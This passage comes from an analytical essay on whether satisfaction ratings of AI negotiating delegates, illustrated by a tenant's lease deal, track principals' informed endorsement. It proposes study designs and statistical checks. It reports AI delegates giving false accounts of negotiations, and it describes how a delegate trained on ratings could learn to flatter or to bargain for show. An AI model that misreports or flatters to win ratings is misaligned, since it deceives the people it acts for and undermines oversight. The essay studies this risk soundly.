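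Evidence from real users suggests that the timing of a rating matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with more potential for such distortion. Some users acted on what the assistant had suggested or drafted and later regretted it. Ratings were lower than usual when people showed signs of having acted against their own values, but people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings.

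That contrast is relevant to the tenant. If her delegate talked her into a lease she dislikes, she might realize her mistake after living with it, and a later rating could reflect this. If the delegate falsely told her that the landlord had refused to go below $1,900, living in the flat would not show her that this was untrue, and she might be just as satisfied a year later. Applying the study to her case is an inference, since few of its conversations can have involved a delegate that struck a deal. The researchers also inferred people's regrets and beliefs from what those people wrote.

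An assistant may also flatter people even when nobody has trained it on satisfaction with deals. In Bergen and Kraus's first experiment, 36.6% of the AI mediator's messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators'. Some students complained that the AI mediator was "too positive". Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to it (an average rise of 0.20 on a five-point scale), but less important after talking to a human mediator (a fall of 0.36). With so few students this is only suggestive, but an adviser that constantly agrees with people may make them less willing to compromise.

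The researchers then told the AI mediator to validate less and to challenge vague answers, and the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Developers can therefore reduce flattery once they look for it. However, a delegate trained on ratings would be under steady pressure to flatter. Bergen and Kraus's system includes a component that estimates a person's priorities and emotional state from what they write, using 11 measures derived from the SVI, so that the mediator can adapt its guidance. A delegate with the same ability could adapt its report to please its principal.

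### Ratings that the delegate does not collect

A defender of satisfaction ratings can reply that these faults lie mostly in how a developer collects the ratings. Before the delegate speaks to the tenant, someone independent of it could ask her what rent she expects. After the negotiation, they could show her the full conversation with the landlord and then ask for her rating. If the delegate had claimed that the landlord would not go lower, she could check whether he had said so.

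Giving the principal the negotiation conversation is a strong reply to the problem of false reports. The judging model in PRESENT detected them by comparing what each agent told its user with what had happened in the negotiation, so a principal with both records would have the same evidence. The conversation would also let her answer the reworded questions about fairness and the delegate's conduct, which she could otherwise only guess at.

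Requiring tenants to read the negotiation would remove much of the convenience that made ratings attractive, because few people will read two hundred messages about a lease. The developer could have another AI system summarise the conversation, but the tenant would then have to trust that system instead. An easier approach is for independent reviewers to read a random sample of deals. A small sample can expose a delegate that often misreports its deals, but it is a weak check on one that rarely does. If reviewers recognised every case, a sample of 20 deals would have a 94% chance of including at least one misreported deal when the delegate misreported 13% of them, but only a 23% chance when it misreported 1.3%.

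Even if the tenant read every word of the negotiation, the delegate could still influence her rating by lowering her expectations during the briefing. To prevent this, an independent interviewer would have to speak to her before the delegate does. If the developer also trained the delegate on ratings from people who had read the conversation, the delegate could learn to bargain in ways that read well. Like the negotiators who were less satisfied after an instant acceptance, the tenant might prefer a $1,900 rent won after six rounds of argument to the same rent agreed in the first. A delegate trained on her rating might then learn to argue for show. The developer could limit this by keeping some independently collected ratings out of training and using them only to check the delegate's work.

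## How the ratings could be tested against endorsement

Ratings that a developer collects independently and keeps out of training could still be a poor guide to endorsement. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same principals to rate a deal soon after it was made and then, once they knew what else had been on offer, to say whether they endorsed it on reflection. No published negotiation study appears to have collected both answers, either from people who bargained for themselves or from people who sent an AI delegate.

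Some researchers have gone back to people months or years after a settlement. *Satisfaction with Custody Mediation*, a survey of 301 litigants, found that their satisfaction straight after mediation was related to their satisfaction six to nine months later. Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, interviewed people immediately after community mediation and again four to eight months later, and found no relationship between how well an agreement solved the immediate problems and its long-term success. In *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001), which followed families for 12 years, parents' satisfaction declined. These studies compare early opinions with later ones, but people do not necessarily know more later about what the other side would have accepted.

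*Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* comes closer in one respect, because it analyses 605 two-party negotiations in which people who had reached an inefficient deal could try to improve it. A deal is inefficient if one party could do better without the other doing worse. Only 20.8% of the people with such a deal entered the phase for improving it. The percentage alone does not show whether the others were content with their deal, which would be a kind of endorsement, or were tired of bargaining or afraid of losing what they had.

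### Expected happiness and choice

The nearest precedent comes from economics, where researchers often use survey answers about happiness to stand in for what well-informed people would choose. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested part of this assumption on 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. Respondents read about pairs of options, such as a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours. Most said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

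The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, but the rate depended heavily on the choice. The table shows five examples. The students' figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Choice | Same option for both | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |
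| More sleep or more income (patients) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Visiting family or saving the fare (students) | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Selective college or sociable college (students) | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Following one's interests or a practical career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |

In the last example, 62% of the students expected to be happier if they followed their interests, but 70% would have chosen the practical career. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, more people would have chosen the money than expected it to make them happier.

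Only 7% of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake. The respondent's own happiness was by far the best single predictor of choices, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped to explain them. Similarly, a tenant could rate a cheap lease in a dull suburb 4 out of 7 and still endorse it because the savings pay for her sister's tuition.

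Those choices were hypothetical, but Benjamin and colleagues (2014) studied a real one in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveying 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital residencies they wanted. A national matching system uses these rankings to assign places and gives students good reason to rank honestly. Each student rated their top four residencies from 1 to 100 on several measures, including how happy they would feel, how satisfied they would be with life, and where the residency would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

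The table compares these ratings with the students' rankings, two residencies at a time.

| Measure | Preferred residency rated higher | Tie | Preferred residency rated lower | Match, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 52% | 27% | 21% | 71% |
| Life satisfaction | 59% | 23% | 18% | 77% |
| Ladder | 65% | 18% | 17% | 80% |

Guessing would have matched half the pairs, so the ratings carried information about the students' choices. The true rates may be lower, because the students reported their rankings first and may have adjusted their ratings to fit. In both studies, overall evaluations of life tended to match choices better than ratings of how happy people felt. This suggests that asking how good the deal is might predict endorsement better than asking how pleased the tenant feels.

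Students also weighted the features of a residency differently in their ratings than in their rankings. In the rankings, prestige counted for 1.4 times as much as the average feature, but in the three ratings it counted for at most 0.4 times as much. The ratings depended less than the rankings on what a student's partner wanted, and more on social life.

Ratings can match choices fairly often despite such differences, because some options are better than others in nearly every respect. Excluding ties, the ladder identified the preferred residency in 78% of comparisons between a student's first and second choices, and in 90% of those between the first and fourth. By analogy, a satisfaction rating might identify an expensive, shabby lease as a bad deal, but be less reliable for a choice like the tenant's, between a lower rent and a longer lease with fresh paint.

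Applying either study to the tenant requires further inferences. The respondents predicted how they would feel about several options, while she rates a single deal after it is made. Choosing an option also differs from endorsing it. In the 2012 surveys, Benjamin and colleagues also asked many respondents which option they would want themselves to choose, a question close to Frankfurt's about which desire a person wants to act on. In 28% of cases, the answer differed from what the respondent expected to choose. A rating that predicted choices perfectly could therefore fail to predict endorsement.

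### A study of principals and their delegates

A direct test could use real but modest deals, like the trades in Project Deal. The researchers would need to learn what else each counterpart would accept, so before the bargaining they could give both sides a list of possible packages and ask them to mark the acceptable ones. For a few randomly chosen pairs, they would then skip the bargaining, draw a package from the list and carry it out if both sides had marked it. Since any pair could be chosen, counterparts would do best to mark their lists honestly.

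If the tenant and her landlord took part, the study would proceed as follows:

1. A computer assigns the tenant at random to a strong or a weak delegate. It makes a separate random choice between a plain and a glowing report of the result.
2. The delegate negotiates. The tenant reads the report and rates the deal at once.
3. The researchers show her the full conversation and the packages the landlord had marked, including $1,850 for 12 months. They ask a few questions to check that she has understood them.
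4. She waits a week, so that her first mood can pass.
5. The researchers ask whether, knowing all this, she approves of the deal. She can approve, reject it or say that she has no settled view.
6. Two weeks later, without giving her new facts, they ask again.

Both reports would be accurate and differ only in tone and emphasis. Delegates sometimes give false reports as well, as they did in the PRESENT tests. A researcher who wanted to study false reports would have to correct them in the third step.

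The study must choose the delegate and the tone of the report in separate random draws, because a better negotiator might also write more pleasing reports. If every strong delegate came with a glowing report, nobody could tell whether the delegate or the report had raised the ratings. With separate draws, half of the strong delegates' principals get a plain report, and every principal counts in both comparisons. Finding that strong delegates raised both ratings and approval would support using ratings. If glowing reports raised ratings without changing approval, ratings would be an unsafe way to compare delegates whose reports differ in tone.

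Such a study would need about 300 principals to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 60% with weak delegates to 75% with strong ones. That is more than four times as many as took part in Project Deal.

Asking for a rating first may influence the verdict, since people may try to be consistent or, noticing that the questions are similar, try to give different answers. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by asking some respondents only about choice and others only about happiness. The average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage points when different people answered the two questions, and 10.8 when the same people answered both. For the same reason, a random group of principals should skip the first rating. Another group should skip the third step, so that the researchers can separate the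 effect of the facts from that of time.

With the counterparts' prior agreement, researchers could also cancel some of the deals that principals reject, say one in ten. Principals would then have a reason to answer carefully, as the medical students did. But their answers would show only whether they prefer the deal to having none. The tenant might keep a lease she disapproves of to avoid moving house, so researchers would still have to ask about approval separately.

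### Correcting for unsteady answers

Random error limits how closely ratings can correlate with verdicts, but researchers can correct for it with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of verdicts)

The sixth step of the study measures how reliable the verdicts are. The less reliable they are, the stronger the underlying correlation that a given observed correlation implies. Suppose ratings have a reliability of .86, like the SVI's instrumental scale, and correlate at .40 with the first verdict. Corrected for unreliability in both measures, the correlation is about .61 if the two rounds of verdicts correlate at .50, but only about .48 if they correlate at .80.

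The corrected figure describes how closely satisfaction and endorsement are related once the noise is removed. Someone with only one rating from the tenant can't remove its noise, so the uncorrected .40 is the relevant figure for predicting her verdict.

The .86 may also be too high, because people answered the four instrumental questions in one sitting, and a good mood that day could raise all four answers. Researchers could check for this by having some principals rate the deal twice before they see the conversation.

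If each principal has a settled view but gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about it 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, two verdicts from the same person will agree 82% of the time (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1). Even a rating that always reflected the settled view would match a single verdict only 90% of the time.

Repeating a survey can also show that random error doesn't fully explain a mismatch. In the 2012 research, 230 of the students answered the survey twice, weeks or months apart, and the researchers used the repeated answers to correct for random error. The correction increased the estimated influence of expected happiness on choice, but purpose, control, family and status still mattered. The students therefore seem to have based their choices partly on things they cared about besides their own happiness.

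A principal who is asked again whether they approve of a deal may remember their first answer and repeat it without rethinking, which can make their verdict look steadier than it is. When 131 of the medical students repeated their survey, typically about two weeks later, only two reported a conflicting ranking. They were recalling a list they had already submitted, so their consistency shows that they reported the list accurately, but is weak evidence that they would have ranked the residencies the same way if they had started over.

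### Why a correlation is not enough

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) recounts a randomised trial in which a combined hormone therapy, given after menopause, increased cardiac events. Doctors had long assumed that hormone therapy would protect women's hearts, because it lowers cholesterol and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease. The therapy presumably did harm in some other way that cholesterol readings could not detect.

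Medical researchers call a measurement that replaces the outcome they care about a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out Prentice's criteria as four conditions. With delegates in place of treatments, ratings as the surrogate and endorsement as the true outcome, they become:

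1. The choice of delegate affects endorsement.
2. The choice of delegate affects ratings.
3. Endorsement depends on ratings.
4. Among principals who give the same rating, endorsement does not depend on the delegate.

In symbols, the fourth condition is:

P(endorse | rating, delegate) = P(endorse | rating)

A correlation between ratings and endorsement bears only on the third condition. To see why the fourth matters, suppose researchers measure principals' approval from 0 to 100. If the delegate writes plain reports, approval equals 10 times the rating plus 20. If it writes glowing reports, approval equals 10 times the rating. Ratings and approval are perfectly correlated within each group. But if the average rating is 5 with plain reports and 6 with glowing ones, average approval is 70 with plain reports and 60 with glowing ones. A developer who chose by ratings would pick the delegate whose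 deals principals approve of less.

The fourth condition can also fail without any flattery. One delegate might get good terms honestly while another gets the same terms by lying to the landlord. If the tenant saw only the terms, she would rate both deals the same, but she would reject the second after reading the conversation.

Testing this condition requires a large study because a small one can easily miss a real difference. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference they could tolerate. If endorsement were near 70%, they would need roughly 650 principals per delegate, all of whom had given the same rating, to estimate the gap in endorsement between two delegates to within about five percentage points.

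Prentice stresses that a surrogate may work for some treatments and fail for others. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol. Ratings might likewise work for comparing delegates that differ in bargaining skill but not delegates that differ in how they report. A developer who trained a delegate on ratings would therefore have to test the ratings again after training, even if they had passed before.

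Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet this standard, and mentions a large trial in which better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol did not bring the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. Even a surrogate that meets the criteria may mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria do not account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Temperament could be a common cause here, since an easygoing tenant may both give high ratings and approve of most deals.

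### Two hundred invented deals

Suppose researchers collected ratings and informed verdicts for 200 deals and sorted the ratings into high and low.

| | Would endorse | Would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 126 | 42 | 168 |
| Low rating | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Overall, principals would endorse 140 of the 200 deals, or 70%. Among deals with high ratings, they would endorse only 75% (126 of 168). Among deals with low ratings, they would reject 56% (18 of 32), compared with 30% overall, so a low rating is more informative than a high one.

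This result depends on how generously people rate. Principals who would endorse the deal give high ratings 90% of the time, but those who would reject it also do so 70% of the time. A high rating is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely from a principal who would endorse the deal as from one who would reject it, while a low rating is three times as likely from one who would reject it (30% compared with 10%).

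With stricter raters, the result could reverse, and satisfaction would be the better signal. Suppose that only 50% of those who would endorse the deal, and 10% of those who would reject it, gave high ratings. A high rating would then raise the chance of endorsement from 70% to 92%, while a low rating would raise the chance of rejection only from 30% to 44%.

The share of deals that principals would endorse matters too. If it were 95%, as it might be for routine purchases, and people rated as generously as in the table, only 14% of low ratings would come from principals who would reject the deal on reflection.

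The table also shows why agreement rates need a benchmark. Ratings and verdicts match in 144 of the 200 deals (72%), close to the 71% for happiness among the medical students. But guessing would have matched only half of the students' comparisons, whereas predicting endorsement every time, regardless of the ratings, would be correct for 70% of these deals.

All these figures depend on the verdicts being free of error and the 200 deals being typical. With only 32 low ratings, chance alone could put the true figure behind the 56% anywhere from about 39% to 72%. A low rating is the stronger warning, but most of the rejected deals did not get one, so a developer who followed up only with the dissatisfied principals would find just 18 of the 60.
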